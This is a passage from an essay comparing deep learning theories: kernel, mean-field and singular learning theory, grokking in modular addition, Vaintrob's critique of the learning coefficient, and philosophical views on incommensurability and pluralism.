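With 10,000 examples, σ² = 1 and vₖ = 1/k², this fraction is 99% for mode 10, 50% for mode 100 and 1% for mode 1,000. The modes beyond 1,000 act almost like extra noise, so we can delete them and raise σ² from 1 to about 1.001. Physicists call this a renormalization step. This is a calculation about a defined model, but it assumes, as kernel theory does, that the features are fixed.

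In *Renormalization in the neural network-quantum field theory correspondence*, Erbin, Lahoche and Samary treat finite width as an interaction added to the Gaussian process. They report that changing the spread of the random weights corresponds to moving along a renormalization flow. Their numerical tests are preliminary and cover only kernels that depend on the difference between two inputs.

More recent work uses renormalization to explain scaling laws, which describe how error falls as data or models grow. In the example above, learning reaches roughly mode √n. If the target's squared components also fall as 1/k², those beyond that mode sum to about 1/√n, so four times as much data halves the squared error. Peraza Coppola and colleagues derived corrections to such laws by adding a weak interaction, which can represent finite width or a change in the loss. For the models they studied, the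 interaction becomes irrelevant as the dataset grows, and the error then follows the Gaussian-process law.

The derivation by Peraza Coppola and colleagues depends on weak nonlinearity and on an assumption about the modes that they checked numerically. Göring and colleagues found the opposite trend on their artificial tasks, where networks outperformed their kernels by a wider margin as the data grew. Those networks probably lie outside the weakly nonlinear class. Peraza Coppola and colleagues also suggest that settings transfer between systems on the same renormalization path, but this is only a proposal.

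Applying renormalization to interpretability is so far a research programme. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) argue that because networks reflect the many scales in natural data, methods for interpreting them should reflect those scales too. Their argument is a reason to look for a suitable coarse-graining procedure, but it does not yet show that one exists.

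### What a derivation would settle

The philosopher Ernest Nagel proposed in 1961 that one theory reduces to another if its laws follow from the other's laws, with the help of principles that link their vocabularies. One such principle links the temperature of a gas to the average energy of its molecules. Thomas Nickles pointed out in 1973 that physicists also use "reduce" in a different sense, in which a general theory turns into a special one as some quantity approaches a limit. Deriving kernel theory from mean-field theory by letting α grow is a reduction in Nickles's sense.

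Where such a derivation works, the two theories may still disagree slightly, but not by enough to make them serious rivals there. Galileo held that falling bodies accelerate at a constant rate, but Newton's law implies that the rate rises by about 0.003% over a fall of 100 metres. Paul Feyerabend argued in 1962 that Galileo's law therefore does not follow from Newton's. The usual reply is that an approximation to it does, and that Newton's theory also shows how good the approximation is. Kernel theory is a similar approximation. In a mean-field network with α = 100, each weight moves by only about 0.01 during training, and the limiting kernel theory treats this movement as zero. If the difference matters for some network, we should trust the more general theory.

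A theory can still be useful after it has been derived from another. Engineers still use the gas law, and theorists would still want kernel theory's explicit formula for the trained function. The physicist Philip Anderson made the related point in 1972 that being able to reduce everything to simple laws does not mean being able to work everything out from them.

Philosophers call a level of description autonomous when its laws hold for many different underlying systems, as the gas law does for both helium and nitrogen. Researchers can test for this in deep learning by changing the architecture or optimizer and checking whether a law still holds. If it does, they can rely on it before anyone has derived it, but if it changes each time, they need a derivation to know where it applies.

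A derivation also would not show which solution a particular network has reached. The magnet equation with J = 1.5 allows both m = 0 and m = 0.86, and deriving that equation from the behaviour of atoms would not rule out either. For a trained network, the outcome also depends on the output scale, the amount of data and the training algorithm, so researchers have to find it by experiment.

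## The view that the theories are rivals

Many apparent conflicts between the five theories arise because the theories describe different networks or different quantities. The conflict between singular learning theory and mean-field theory is harder to resolve, because theorists can use either one to calculate the free energy of the same small Bayesian network that learns modular addition. Dmitry Vaintrob argues that the two calculations disagree and that the mean-field one is right.

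### Grokking and its explanations

Addition modulo P keeps only the remainder after dividing by P, so 50 + 10 = 7 modulo 53. There are 53² = 2,809 sums modulo 53, and researchers train a network on some of them and test it on the rest. The network often fits every training sum early but does badly on the others for a long time, then abruptly starts getting those right too. Alethea Power and others reported this delayed generalization in 2022 and named it grokking.

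A two-layer network whose neurons square their inputs can solve the task with waves. Suppose that a neuron turns the two numbers n and m into cos A and cos B, where A = 2πkn/P and B = 2πkm/P for some frequency k. Squaring cos A + cos B produces the term

2 cos A cos B = cos(A + B) + cos(A − B).

The first part depends only on n + m modulo P, which is the answer. The unwanted parts cancel when the network adds up many neurons with suitably shifted waves. Such a network also correctly computes sums that were not in its training data.

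Theorists have explained the late switch to this solution in at least three ways. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, favour a delayed move from the kernel regime, where the network fits the training sums with almost fixed features, to the feature-learning regime, where it finds better ones. They ask whether fixed features fail because of the particular kernels involved or because of modular addition itself. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, describe networks trained long enough to reach equilibrium, and look for an abrupt change as the noise, the amount of data or the width varies. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, describe the switch as a move between two basins, which are regions of low loss with different learning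 coefficients λ.

The first explanation is about when the change happens during training. It can be true alongside either of the others, which are about the solutions a Bayesian learner prefers. Cullen and colleagues make the same division, in which λ ranks the basins and the optimizer determines when the network moves between them. Only the second and third explanations could conflict.

### Vaintrob's argument

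Vaintrob (2025), in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, accepts Watanabe's theorem and agrees that it becomes exact for any fixed network with enough data, but he denies that it describes networks of realistic size with realistic amounts of data.

The disputed quantity is the estimated learning coefficient, λ̂. It is roughly the slope of the free energy against ln n, after subtracting the unavoidable loss. In singular learning theory, this slope approaches λ as n grows, and λ depends on the shape of the loss at a singularity. For a loss of w⁴, the parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill a volume proportional to ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. The loss near more complicated singularities can be rewritten as a product of such powers, so λ is always rational.

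In the mean-field description, the learner draws each neuron's weights from one distribution, which the task has shaped. The free energy is then, to a first approximation, the number of neurons times a per-neuron term, which is an integral over the distribution. As a toy example, suppose learning widens one weight's distribution from a Gaussian with variance 1 to one with variance 3. The divergence from the prior is ½(2 − ln 3), or about 0.45 nats per neuron and 451 nats for 1,000 neurons. Vaintrob points out that such an integral need not be rational, so it cannot in general be the λ of a singularity.

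The theories have to be tested on what determines λ̂, not on whether it is rational, because no measurement can distinguish a rational number from an irrational one. If Vaintrob is right, λ̂ depends on how the whole population of neurons is distributed, and knowing the singularity would not help predict it.

He also argues that exact singularities are fragile. The loss a²b² has λ = 1/2, but adding 0.001(a² + b²) turns the minimum into an ordinary bowl with λ = 1. Real networks have many small imperfections of this kind, for example when they approximate a polynomial with a different nonlinear function. Strictly applied, the theorem should therefore usually give the ordinary value of half the number of parameters, apart from small corrections for symmetries of the architecture.

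A defender can use the same example, because the bowl becomes visible only at a loss of about 0.001², and a learner needs around a million examples to detect it. With far fewer examples, the singular loss's value of 1/2 is the better approximation, up to logarithmic factors. Vaintrob allows for this. He asks for which problems and at what scales an idealized singular loss predicts the learner's behaviour, and objects that researchers assume the answer.

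### The mean-field calculation

The mean-field analysis Vaintrob relies on is almost certainly by Rubin and colleagues. They train with Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with weight decay and added random noise. At equilibrium, the network's weights follow a Bayesian posterior, in which the noise level σ² determines how closely the network must match the labels. Lowering σ² has a similar effect to adding data.

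For modular addition, Rubin and colleagues study a two-layer network with squaring neurons. They use the symmetries of the task to reduce the posterior to one variable for each frequency. Let Φ be the strength of a frequency in a neuron's weights, and let a be the share of the target that the network has not yet learned. The probability of Φ is then proportional to e^(−E), where

E(Φ) = P[Φ − ua²Φ² + (γ/3)Φ³].

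The first term is the prior's penalty on large weights. The second is the reward for reducing the error, and its strength u grows as 1/σ⁴. The third is an extra penalty on large weights, which Rubin and colleagues chose partly to keep the frequencies separate.

1. At high noise, E is lowest at Φ = 0. The neurons are random and the network has learned nothing (a = 1).
2. As the noise falls, a second minimum appears at a large Φ and deepens. It draws level with the first when (ua²)² = 4γ/3. With their settings (P = 401 and 1,000 neurons), this rough condition gives σ² ≈ 0.24, while their full numerical solution gives 0.227.
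3. Some neurons now move to the second minimum and take up the frequency. This lowers a, which weakens the reward, so the other neurons no longer gain by following. The two kinds of neuron coexist, much as droplets coexist with vapour.
4. At σ² ≈ 0.175, a has fallen to about 0.7. Below this noise level, the second minimum is the lower one and almost every neuron is in it.

The weights at the second minimum match the cosine waves that Andrey Gromov had found in 2023 in networks trained on this task.

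The evidence for the modular addition predictions is less direct than Vaintrob suggests when he writes that experiments confirm them. Rubin and colleagues solved the equations for modular addition numerically and compared the result with Gromov's networks. Their own training experiments used a different task, in which the target is a linear function of one hidden direction in the input plus a cubic correction. They trained 200 networks at each of several sizes, starting from 700 neurons, 150 input dimensions and 3,000 examples. The cubic part appeared sharply at about σ² = 0.18, and the distribution of the weights came closer to the prediction as they scaled everything up. They estimate that a fixed kernel would need about 500,000 examples to learn the cubic part.

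The modular calculation also differs from ordinary grokking. It trains on all P² sums and varies the noise, so it locates the switch at a noise level rather than at a fraction of sums seen, as Vaintrob and Greenspan's summary suggests. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that it also replaces sums over training examples with averages over all inputs, which removes the gap between training and test error. They report that the feature learning also occurs with finite datasets, where the gap is visible. The calculation is therefore good evidence about how the population of neurons changes, but it includes no measurement of λ̂, and Vaintrob only inferred what λ̂ should be.

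### A matrix without a gap

Vaintrob considers his second example more damaging. A two-layer network without nonlinear functions learns a fixed matrix M as a product of two smaller trainable ones. The free energy has an exact formula in terms of M's singular values, which measure how much M stretches inputs in different directions. If some singular values are exactly zero, the loss has a singularity and Watanabe's theorem applies. The learner also needs well over 1/s² examples to distinguish the smallest non-zero singular value, s, from zero.

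In trained networks, the singular values of weight matrices mostly follow a power law, sᵢ ≈ i^(−α), with α between about 0.3 and 0.5, so they become small but do not reach zero. With α = 0.5, there is no clear cutoff beyond which to treat the values as zero and apply the theorem to the rest. Detecting the i-th value takes about 1/sᵢ² units of data, which here equals i. The 100th value takes about 100 units and the 101st about 101, so no amount of data makes the 100th clearly detectable while the 101st stays hidden. The apparent rank of the matrix keeps rising with n, and λ depends on the rank.

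Vaintrob reports that the singular approximation fails badly here and gets even the power of n in the free energy wrong. He leaves out most of the mathematics. He also concedes that factorizing one matrix may be a poor model of how whole networks learn, and that the part of the spectrum outside the power law may matter more than he assumes. The example does show that for the singular approximation to work, the small singular values must be clearly separated from the large ones as well as numerous.

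### Grokking as a choice between basins

Cullen and colleagues study nearly the same network as Rubin and colleagues, with two layers, squaring neurons and a squared loss. They proved a formula for λ at a typical generalizing solution. A neuron has 2p input weights and p output weights, where p is the modulus. Doubling its input weights and dividing its output weights by four leaves the function unchanged, so only 3p − 1 of the 3p directions matter. If K neurons contribute independently,

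λ = K(3p − 1)/2.

In their main experiment, p was 53 and K was 1,024, which gives λ = 80,896. Half the number of parameters is 81,408, so the singular correction is only 0.6%. It comes entirely from the rescaling of each neuron, one of the small architectural corrections that Vaintrob allows for. The value of λ is also about 29 times the number of possible sums, but the expansion in n is meant for datasets much larger than λ.

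The formulas also give the memorizing solution the lower λ, although on Cullen and colleagues' account it should have the higher one. They derived a λ of at most pK/2, or 27,136, for memorization. The two values are not directly comparable, because the one for memorization assumes frozen input weights and so leaves out two thirds of the parameters. Cullen and colleagues also allow for solutions that use fewer distinct neurons than the network has. The generalizing solution could use at most 343 distinct neurons, out of 1,024, for its λ to fall below 27,136.

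Their measurements fit the basin account better than their formulas do. Across 100 runs, λ̂ rose to a peak and then fell while accuracy on the held-out sums climbed, even though they estimated λ̂ from the training data alone. Vaintrob does not dispute such results; he objects only to explaining the value of λ̂ by a singularity. He and Nina Panickssery had studied λ̂ in modular addition in 2023, and he regards it as a good measure of effective complexity.

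The most direct test of the formula does not distinguish between the two theories. Cullen and colleagues found that the final λ̂ grew in proportion to both K and p. A mean-field theorist would also expect λ̂ to be proportional to width, because every neuron adds the same amount. The numerical value of λ̂ could distinguish the theories, but Cullen and colleagues' estimates for the same trained network varied by orders of magnitude when they changed only the sampler's settings.

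### Data first or width first

Watanabe's theorem applies to a fixed number of parameters as n goes to infinity. Mean-field theory takes the width to infinity first, and according to Vaintrob its prediction holds as long as n is below some exponential function of the number of neurons. The order of these limits matters even in a model with no singularity.

Consider 1,000 parameters with a standard Gaussian prior and the loss

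L(w) = ½ Σᵢ 4^(−i) wᵢ².

Each parameter affects the loss a quarter as much as the one before. The i-th parameter contributes ½ to λ̂ once the number of examples, n, is well above 4^i, and almost nothing before that. At n = 1 million, only about the first ten have contributed, and λ̂ ≈ 4.7. If we keep n fixed and let the number of parameters go to infinity, λ̂ stays at 4.7. If we instead keep 1,000 parameters and let n go to infinity, λ̂ rises to 500, but only after about 10⁶⁰² examples. Both limits are correct, but the second is useless in practice because no dataset could have that many examples.

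In *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, Vaintrob makes a similar argument about a neural network with 128 neurons, 256 weights and one input that has to learn the function that is zero everywhere. He splits the network's output into a series of increasingly wiggly polynomials and shows that the later ones have very small coefficients. A learner with n examples can detect only about (ln n)² of these polynomials. This suggests that λ̂ grows like (ln n)², and the free energy like (ln n)³, until λ̂ levels off at the true λ. His sampling experiment agreed with this growth, but he warns that such measurements are "notoriously finicky" and that he can prove only an upper limit on λ̂.

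Vaintrob originally gave the true λ as 64 and concluded that λ̂ would reach it only with an astronomical amount of data. A reader pointed out in the comments on *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* that the true value is much lower, and Watanabe told Vaintrob the same by email. Vaintrob conceded the error but maintained that the basic problem remains.

The correction could matter a great deal, because if λ̂ grows like (ln n)², a plateau ten times lower would divide the required ln n by about 3.2, reducing the number of examples needed from 10³⁰ to about 3 billion. The reader also questioned how far the argument generalizes, since the true λ does not grow with width in a two-layer linear network. Vaintrob agreed that λ is much lower in that case and for some special nonlinear functions.

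### Do the expansions work at moderate n?

In a debate between two commenters on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory*, one defended singular learning theory and objected to calling it a theory of infinite data. The commenter argued that much of it concerns the loss averaged over all possible examples, and that an average is an ordinary statistical idealization. The theory's expansion in n, the number of training examples, becomes more accurate as n grows, but scientists in many fields successfully use such expansions at finite n. On this view, researchers cannot determine from theory alone when the expansions are valid, so they have to do experiments. The commenter added that many examples in Watanabe's textbooks show the predicted effects without enormous n.

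The other commenter agreed that nobody should rule this out in principle, but thought the terms the theory treats as small are probably larger than the leading ones in overparameterized networks. In that case, a Bayesian learner would already prefer simple functions before λ ln n became the main reason. The commenter also thought theorists could estimate the terms' sizes without waiting for experiments.

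Either of two terms in the expansion could easily decide which solution is preferred. If two solutions differ by 40 in λ, their leading terms differ by about 430 nats at n = 50,000. The other term stays bounded as n grows, but it can still be large. In a network with a million parameters, a difference of 0.001 nats per parameter in that term would add up to 1,000 nats and could reverse the preference. Past success with small models is therefore weak evidence about large ones. Vaintrob accepts that the singular description works for models with around 20 parameters.

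### What kind of conflict this is

The theorems do not contradict each other, because they take the limits in different orders. The conflict is over which approximation fits a real network. If one theorist uses a singularity to predict λ̂ for 1,024 squaring neurons trained on 2,000 sums, and another uses the distribution of neurons, they are predicting the same quantity in the same system. If their predictions differ, at most one is right. This case meets all three conditions for rivalry.

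The conflict is also narrower than one between singular learning theory and mean-field theory as a whole, since it concerns whether a singularity fixes the value of λ̂. A researcher can use λ̂ to compare solutions without believing that it does, and most of the experimental work needs only the comparison. On this question, Vaintrob has the stronger case for large networks. The power-law matrices and the toy model above both show how λ̂ can remain far from its limit at any practical n, and the mean-field account would also predict the agreement that Cullen and colleagues found with their formula. But for modular addition, he relies on an inference from Rubin and colleagues' theory rather than a measurement of λ̂.

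Several measurements on one small network could settle the matter.

| Change | If a singularity fixes λ̂ | If the population of neurons fixes λ̂ |
|---|---|---|
| More data, same width | Levels off at the calculated λ | Follows the changing distribution of neurons |
| More neurons, same data | (3p − 1)/2 per neuron, if all contribute independently | A constant per neuron, given by the mean-field integral |
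| A different smooth prior | No change once n is large enough | Changes with the distribution of neurons |

A plateau in the first test would not be enough, because the distribution of neurons might also stop changing. The plateau's height would have to match the calculated λ. Researchers would therefore need to calibrate the sampler first, for example on deep linear networks, where λ is known exactly, and then keep its settings fixed. The change of prior may be the easiest test, since it only requires comparing two estimates.

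The answer might differ between parts of the network. Vaintrob expects singularities to matter in low-dimensional parts of a model, such as the separate frequencies in modular addition, once theorists have accounted for the larger effect of the whole population. He calls for a theory that combines the two. If he is right, λ̂ would be mainly a mean-field quantity with a smaller singular contribution, and the two theories would be rivals only about its total value.

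## The view that the theories cannot be fully compared

The two sides in the dispute over λ̂ agree on what to measure. Other arguments between deep learning theorists are harder to settle, because two theorists can disagree about whether a network generalizes well and both be right by their own definitions. Philosophers of science call an extreme form of this problem incommensurability.

### Kuhn and Feyerabend

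The word "incommensurable" comes from geometry. The side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length, however small, fits a whole number of times into both. Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend first applied the idea to rival scientific theories in print in 1962.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, Kuhn originally used "incommensurability" for several differences between rival schools. The schools use the same terms with different meanings. For example, Ptolemy counted the sun as a planet but not the earth, and Copernicus did the reverse. The schools also disagree about which problems matter and what counts as a solution. Many scientists at first rejected Newton's theory because it didn't explain why bodies attract each other, which they thought any mechanics had to do. Kuhn even suggested that rival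 schools see different things when they look at the same object. Feyerabend applied the term to fewer theories but made a stronger claim about them. He thought the meaning of every term in a universal theory depends on the theory, so no prediction from one such theory can logically contradict a prediction from an incommensurable one.

Neither Kuhn nor Feyerabend concluded that comparison is impossible. The diagonal of a square is about 1.414 times as long as its side, even though no unit fits a whole number of times into both. Astronomers could check Ptolemy's and Copernicus's predictions against the same planetary positions. Feyerabend regarded Brownian motion, the random jitter of small particles in a fluid, as a crucial experiment between two incommensurable theories of heat. Kuhn denied only that some rule would lead every reasonable scientist to choose the same theory. Scientists can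 reasonably disagree because they can give different weights to accuracy, scope and simplicity.

Kuhn later extended the idea from successive theories to neighbouring specialities whose members were trained differently. This version could apply to deep learning theory, where statisticians, physicists and algebraic geometers all study the same networks.

### What "generalization" means

Classical learning theorists study the gap between training and test error, and want a worst-case guarantee. Physicists and kernel theorists usually want the average test error as a function of the number of training examples. In singular learning theory, the generalization error is the expected KL divergence between the true distribution and a Bayesian learner's predictions. This error approaches λ/n as the number of training examples n grows, where λ is the learning coefficient.

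These definitions can rank two networks in opposite orders. In *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022) say they want to explain the gap, not the test loss, so they describe an untrained network as generalizing perfectly. With ten classes, such a network gets about 90% of both the training and the test images wrong, so its gap is zero. The small Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained on true labels had a gap of 14 points but made far fewer mistakes.

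Translating between the gap and the test error is easy, because the test error is the training error plus the gap. The Bayesian quantity is harder to translate. Suppose there are two possible labels. If a learner picks the likelier label according to its own probabilities, its extra mistakes, above the unavoidable ones, are at most twice the average error in those probabilities. Pinsker's inequality limits that error to √(KL/2). Since the expected KL is about λ/n, we get

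expected extra test error ≤ √(2λ/n), approximately, for large n.

This translation works in only one direction, because a low error rate doesn't imply a low Bayesian generalization error. With two possible labels, a learner that gives every correct label a probability of 0.51 makes no mistakes, yet its log-loss of 0.67 nats is almost as bad as the 0.69 it would get by giving both labels equal probability.

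### What "feature" means

Göring and colleagues sort definitions of a feature into three families. In kernel theory, features are the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights. Other theorists define them as the independent patterns (eigenfunctions) of the last hidden layer's similarity function. Interpretability researchers usually mean a direction in a layer's activations that represents some property of the input, such as fur.

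A network with 10 million weights and 2,000 neurons in its last hidden layer has 10 million features under the kernel definition and at most 2,000 under the last-layer definition. That layer could hold more than 2,000 under the interpretability definition, because features are then directions that don't have to be at right angles to each other.

Whether true labels lead to different features than shuffled labels also depends on the definition used and the layer measured. In Göring and colleagues' shuffled-label experiments, the last-layer measure didn't distinguish true labels from shuffled ones, but a measure taken from interpretability research did so in the first layer of a fully connected network. With 20,000 examples and true labels, that layer represented a few important features and almost nothing else. This pattern did not appear with shuffled labels.

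Most of this is ordinary ambiguity. If a kernel theorist says "derivatives" and a mean-field theorist says "last-layer activations", they will understand each other. The interpretability definition is harder to translate, because nobody has a formula for when a direction represents something that people would recognize. Simon and colleagues similarly write that semantically meaningful functions are hard to characterize mathematically.

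### What counts as a successful theory

Dotan and Milli (2019), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, argue that machine learning has incommensurable standards even where the meanings of its terms are not a problem. They discuss types of model, not theories of learning. Their example is AlexNet, a neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition with an error rate of 16.4%, about ten percentage points below the runner-up's. Neural networks do especially well with large datasets, and ImageNet was unusually large. In 2010 it had 1,461,406 images, compared with 19,737 in PASCAL VOC, an older and better-established competition. Many people still took AlexNet's win as evidence that neural networks were simply better. Neural networks had won four other vision competitions in the 16 months before that win, with much less effect on the field. Dotan and Milli conclude that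 researchers changed their favoured model and their favoured test together.

Dotan and Milli think that differences in meaning matter less in machine learning because its researchers theorize little about the world. This reason doesn't apply to learning theorists, who do propose theories, but the point about standards does.

Chatterjee and Zielinski give seven criteria for a theory of generalization, including that it must explain why the same training setup generalizes from true labels but memorizes random ones, and that it must apply to real networks instead of infinitely wide ones. They object that kernel theory only replaces the question about labels with another, which is why kernel regression generalizes from true labels and not from random ones. According to their own theory, gradient descent generalizes when the gradients of different examples point in similar directions, so that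 no single example has much influence. They believe this theory meets all seven criteria, although they say some need further work.

Simon and colleagues also want seven things from a theory, but their list is different and includes accurate predictions, simple insight and practical use. They accept infinite width as a tool. A theory of infinitely wide networks that predicted the behaviour of real ones to within 1% would do very well on their list but fail one of Chatterjee and Zielinski's criteria. Each group has drawn up a list that suits its own approach, as Kuhn would have expected.

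Theorists also disagree about the value of a proof. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defends PAC bounds, a classical family of guarantees that hold with high probability. It argues that even loose bounds help explain why networks often generalize better with more data. Chatterjee and Zielinski argue that many bounds can't explain this because they depend on the size of the weights, which tends to grow with the training set, so the bounds get worse as data are added.

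They are also sceptical of results that hold only for very large datasets. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, has about 25 million weights of 32 bits each, so there are finitely many possible ResNet-50s. Elementary statistics therefore guarantees a small gap between training and test accuracy once there are enough examples. Limiting the gap to 10 percentage points this way takes roughly 28 billion images, some 20,000 times as many as are in ImageNet's training set. The guarantee is valid but doesn't explain why ResNet-50 generalizes from the images it is actually trained on.

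This objection is weaker against Watanabe's theorem, which shows how fast the error falls, not just that it falls. But *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that with finite data the theorem's errors could be exponentially large in something like the number of parameters.

### Which problems matter

In 2023 Joar Skalse criticized singular learning theory for failing to explain why neural networks generalize. His main example, defended in the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, is a Bayesian learner that uses 15 parameters to fit polynomials. He arranged the parameters so that a complicated polynomial has a lower λ than a simple one. The learner meets the theory's assumptions, but Skalse argues that it would generalize badly from little data.

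Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, replied that λ is supposed to depend on how the parameters are arranged. The theory correctly gives the average error of a Bayesian learner with many examples, which he finds a very satisfying answer. He accepted that most people train networks by SGD and care about other things, such as the error on finite samples. He suggested that a better title for Skalse's post would say that the deep learning community is interested in something other than what the theory currently provides.

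Another defender conceded that the theory doesn't yet explain why neural networks in particular generalize, and at most shows how overparameterized models can. Skalse didn't find it very mysterious that such models can generalize, and as far as he could tell, he and the defender had no technical disagreement left. The defender added that he now thought the theory was valuable for understanding phase transitions and emergent structure, rather than for explaining generalization.

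This is a mild case of what Kuhn described. Skalse treats the unsolved problem as a serious fault in the theory, while the defender treats it as work for later. But they understood each other without much difficulty and needed only a few comments to find where they differed.

### One curve and three standards

Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs, fits all its training images, and halves its test errors each time the training set quadruples. A perfect classifier would make almost no mistakes. The numbers below are invented, except those that follow by arithmetic.

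| Training images | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured test error | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Guarantee, if the network compresses to 5,000 bits | 132% | 66% | 33% | 16% |
| Prediction from an unproved formula | 21% | 10.5% | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| Bayesian error λ/n in nats, if λ = 50 | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 0.0031 | 0.0008 |
| Limit on test error implied by λ/n | 32% | 16% | 7.9% | 4.0% |

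A theorist who wants a rigorous bound could say that the compression guarantee explains the curve, because it shows why the error has to be low with enough data, and the bound falls at the right rate. This theorist would not mind that the bound is more than six times too high, or useless for the two smaller training sets. They would consider the unproved formula only a well-supported conjecture, since nothing guarantees that it will work at 256,000 images.

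For a theorist with Simon and colleagues' priorities, the formula comes closest to an explanation if someone calculated it from the network and the data before measuring the errors. A formula fitted to the curve afterwards would only describe the curve. The guarantee of 16% doesn't explain why the error is 2.5% rather than 10%.

A singular learning theorist would use the geometry of the loss to explain why the Bayesian error falls as λ/n. But the theorem explains this curve only if the network behaves like a Bayesian learner and 1,000 images are already enough for the theorem to apply.

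Chatterjee and Zielinski would probably accept none of these explanations as they stand. They would also ask for the curve with random labels, which stays at 50%, and want one theory to account for both curves.

The numbers in the table are all compatible, so the three theorists can agree on them and still disagree about whether anybody has explained the curve. The translation also makes a real conflict possible. If λ were 10, the limit at 64,000 images would be 1.8%, below the measured 2.5%. The singular learning theorist would then have to accept either that the network does worse than the Bayesian learner or that the dataset is still too small for the theorem to apply.

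### Replies to the incommensurability view

Feyerabend's version of incommensurability doesn't fit learning theory, because the theories have many consequences that can be compared. Anyone can count a network's mistakes on 10,000 test images without first accepting kernel theory or singular learning theory. Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient during training, which is a more complete record than researchers in most sciences can get of what they study.

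Some measurements do depend on a prior choice. Several studies have reported that different networks represent their inputs in similar ways, but Simon and colleagues cite recent work showing that this result depends crucially on how one measures similarity. Researchers can report several measures, so this dependence doesn't prevent comparison.

Philosophers have also argued that theories can conflict without sharing meanings. *Incommensurability* (Sankey, 2006) describes Israel Scheffler's reply that two terms can differ in sense and still refer to the same thing, so statements that use them can contradict each other. A singular learning theorist thinks of λ̂ as a property of a singularity and a mean-field theorist thinks of it as a sum over neurons, but both refer to the number that the sampler produces. Sankey notes that the reply fails where the reference changes too. "Feature" refers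 to different things in different theories, so the theorists have to say which features they mean.

Kuhn accepted part of this. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1982), he distinguished translating a theory from interpreting it, and held that only interpretation is both possible and necessary. He came to compare a historian of science to someone who learns a second language. He insisted that translation fails only for small groups of connected terms. A theorist who reads both Watanabe and Jacot is in the position of Kuhn's historian, but has an easier task because both write in ordinary mathematics. Some terms have proved translations, such as the one between λ and code length.

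Dudley Shapere asked whether incommensurable theories could be rivals. If two theories had no comparable consequences, they couldn't give incompatible answers to the same question. So anyone who thinks kernel theory and mean-field theory compete must also think they are at least partly commensurable.

### What remains after translation

Some disagreements become sharper once the terms are clear. *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting* (2026) uses "feature learning strength" to mean how much a network's features change during training. According to the paper, existing theories often imply that stronger feature learning improves generalization, but in practice an intermediate strength tends to work best. If both claims are about the test error of the same network, they conflict, and an experiment can decide between them. The experiment has to account for stronger feature learning generally taking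 more training steps.

The disagreement about standards remains even when everyone uses the same words. No measurement can show how much accuracy a theorist should give up for a proof, or whether explaining phase transitions matters more than explaining test error. But this disagreement is about what to value in a theory, and it doesn't make the theories incompatible. It is also easier to resolve for a particular purpose. Someone who must promise a maximum error rate for the cat and dog classifier, and has no images to spare for testing, needs the 16% guarantee. The formula is more useful for deciding whether to collect another 48,000 images.

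## The view that several theories should be kept

If no theory is best for every purpose, researchers may do well to keep several. Philosophers call this position scientific pluralism, and it is a stronger claim than the observation that a field has several theories. It has two main forms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Pluralism* (2021) describes. "Competitive" pluralists keep rival explanations open only until scientists can identify the right one. "Compatible" pluralists expect several explanations to last because each covers part of a complex system. Both terms come from the philosopher Sandra Mitchell.

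### Combining models of single causes

Mitchell's own version is integrative pluralism. Her main example is the division of labour among workers in insect colonies. In *Why integrative pluralism?*, she argues that each scientific model describes what one cause would do if nothing else interfered. A model of genetic differences between workers does not cover the effects of age or learning, so it cannot contradict a model of those effects.

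Biologists have to combine the models to explain how a particular colony divides its labour, and the right combination varies. Honeybee colonies are genetically diverse, but most ant colonies are not, so an explanation that works for honeybees will often fail for ants. Mitchell therefore doesn't expect a general theory of the division of labour. But she holds that only one integrated explanation is true for honeybees, and that proposed explanations of a specific case compete.

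She describes three ways to combine models. If the causes act independently, scientists can add their effects by a mechanical rule, as physicists add forces. If the causes interact, scientists may be able to build a joint model of a limited class of systems, which she calls local theoretical unification. In the messiest cases, they can only put together an explanation of one system. Her example is Lake Erie, where ecologists try to model invading mussels, falling phosphorus levels, toxic chemicals and fishing all at once.

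Mitchell contrasts her view with "isolationist" pluralism, in which each approach answers only its own questions. Biologists often separate questions about how a behaviour evolved, what it is for, how it develops and what triggers it. Paul Sherman argued that hypotheses compete only if they answer the same kind of question. Mitchell objects that the answers can depend on each other. Genes limit the variation that natural selection can act on, and selection changes the genes. The same is true of learning theory, because the solution an optimizer reaches can depend on whether the features change during training.

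Her scheme fits some of the five theories better than others. Implicit-bias theory isolates the effect of the optimizer, and singular learning theory isolates the shape of the loss. Kernel and mean-field theory, however, describe the same process under different conditions, not two causes that act together, so a theorist has to choose between them or find a theory that covers both.

Deulofeu and Suárez (2023), in *Pluralism and complexity without integration?*, argue that integration suits only a specific class of complex systems, and that nobody should assume it is the best strategy without knowing more about the system or the research community. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers still have much to work out about what integration involves and when it succeeds.

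### Keeping competitors alive

Hasok Chang (2016), in *History and Philosophy of Science in the Service of Scientific Pluralism*, wants each field to maintain several "systems of practice", meaning sets of activities directed at particular aims. His pluralism doesn't require theories to be combined, or even to be consistent.

Chemists in the 19th century had at least five such systems for studying atoms. Some measured the weights in which substances combine, some split compounds with electricity, and others classified organic molecules. Amedeo Avogadro proposed that hydrogen gas consists of pairs of hydrogen atoms. Electrochemists objected that two atoms with the same charge should repel each other. Avogadro was right about hydrogen, but the electrochemists' approach later led to the discovery of ions. By the 1860s chemists had merged three of the systems and agreed that water is H₂O. Chang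 points out that the merged theory neglected why bonds form and break, a question the electrochemists kept working on.

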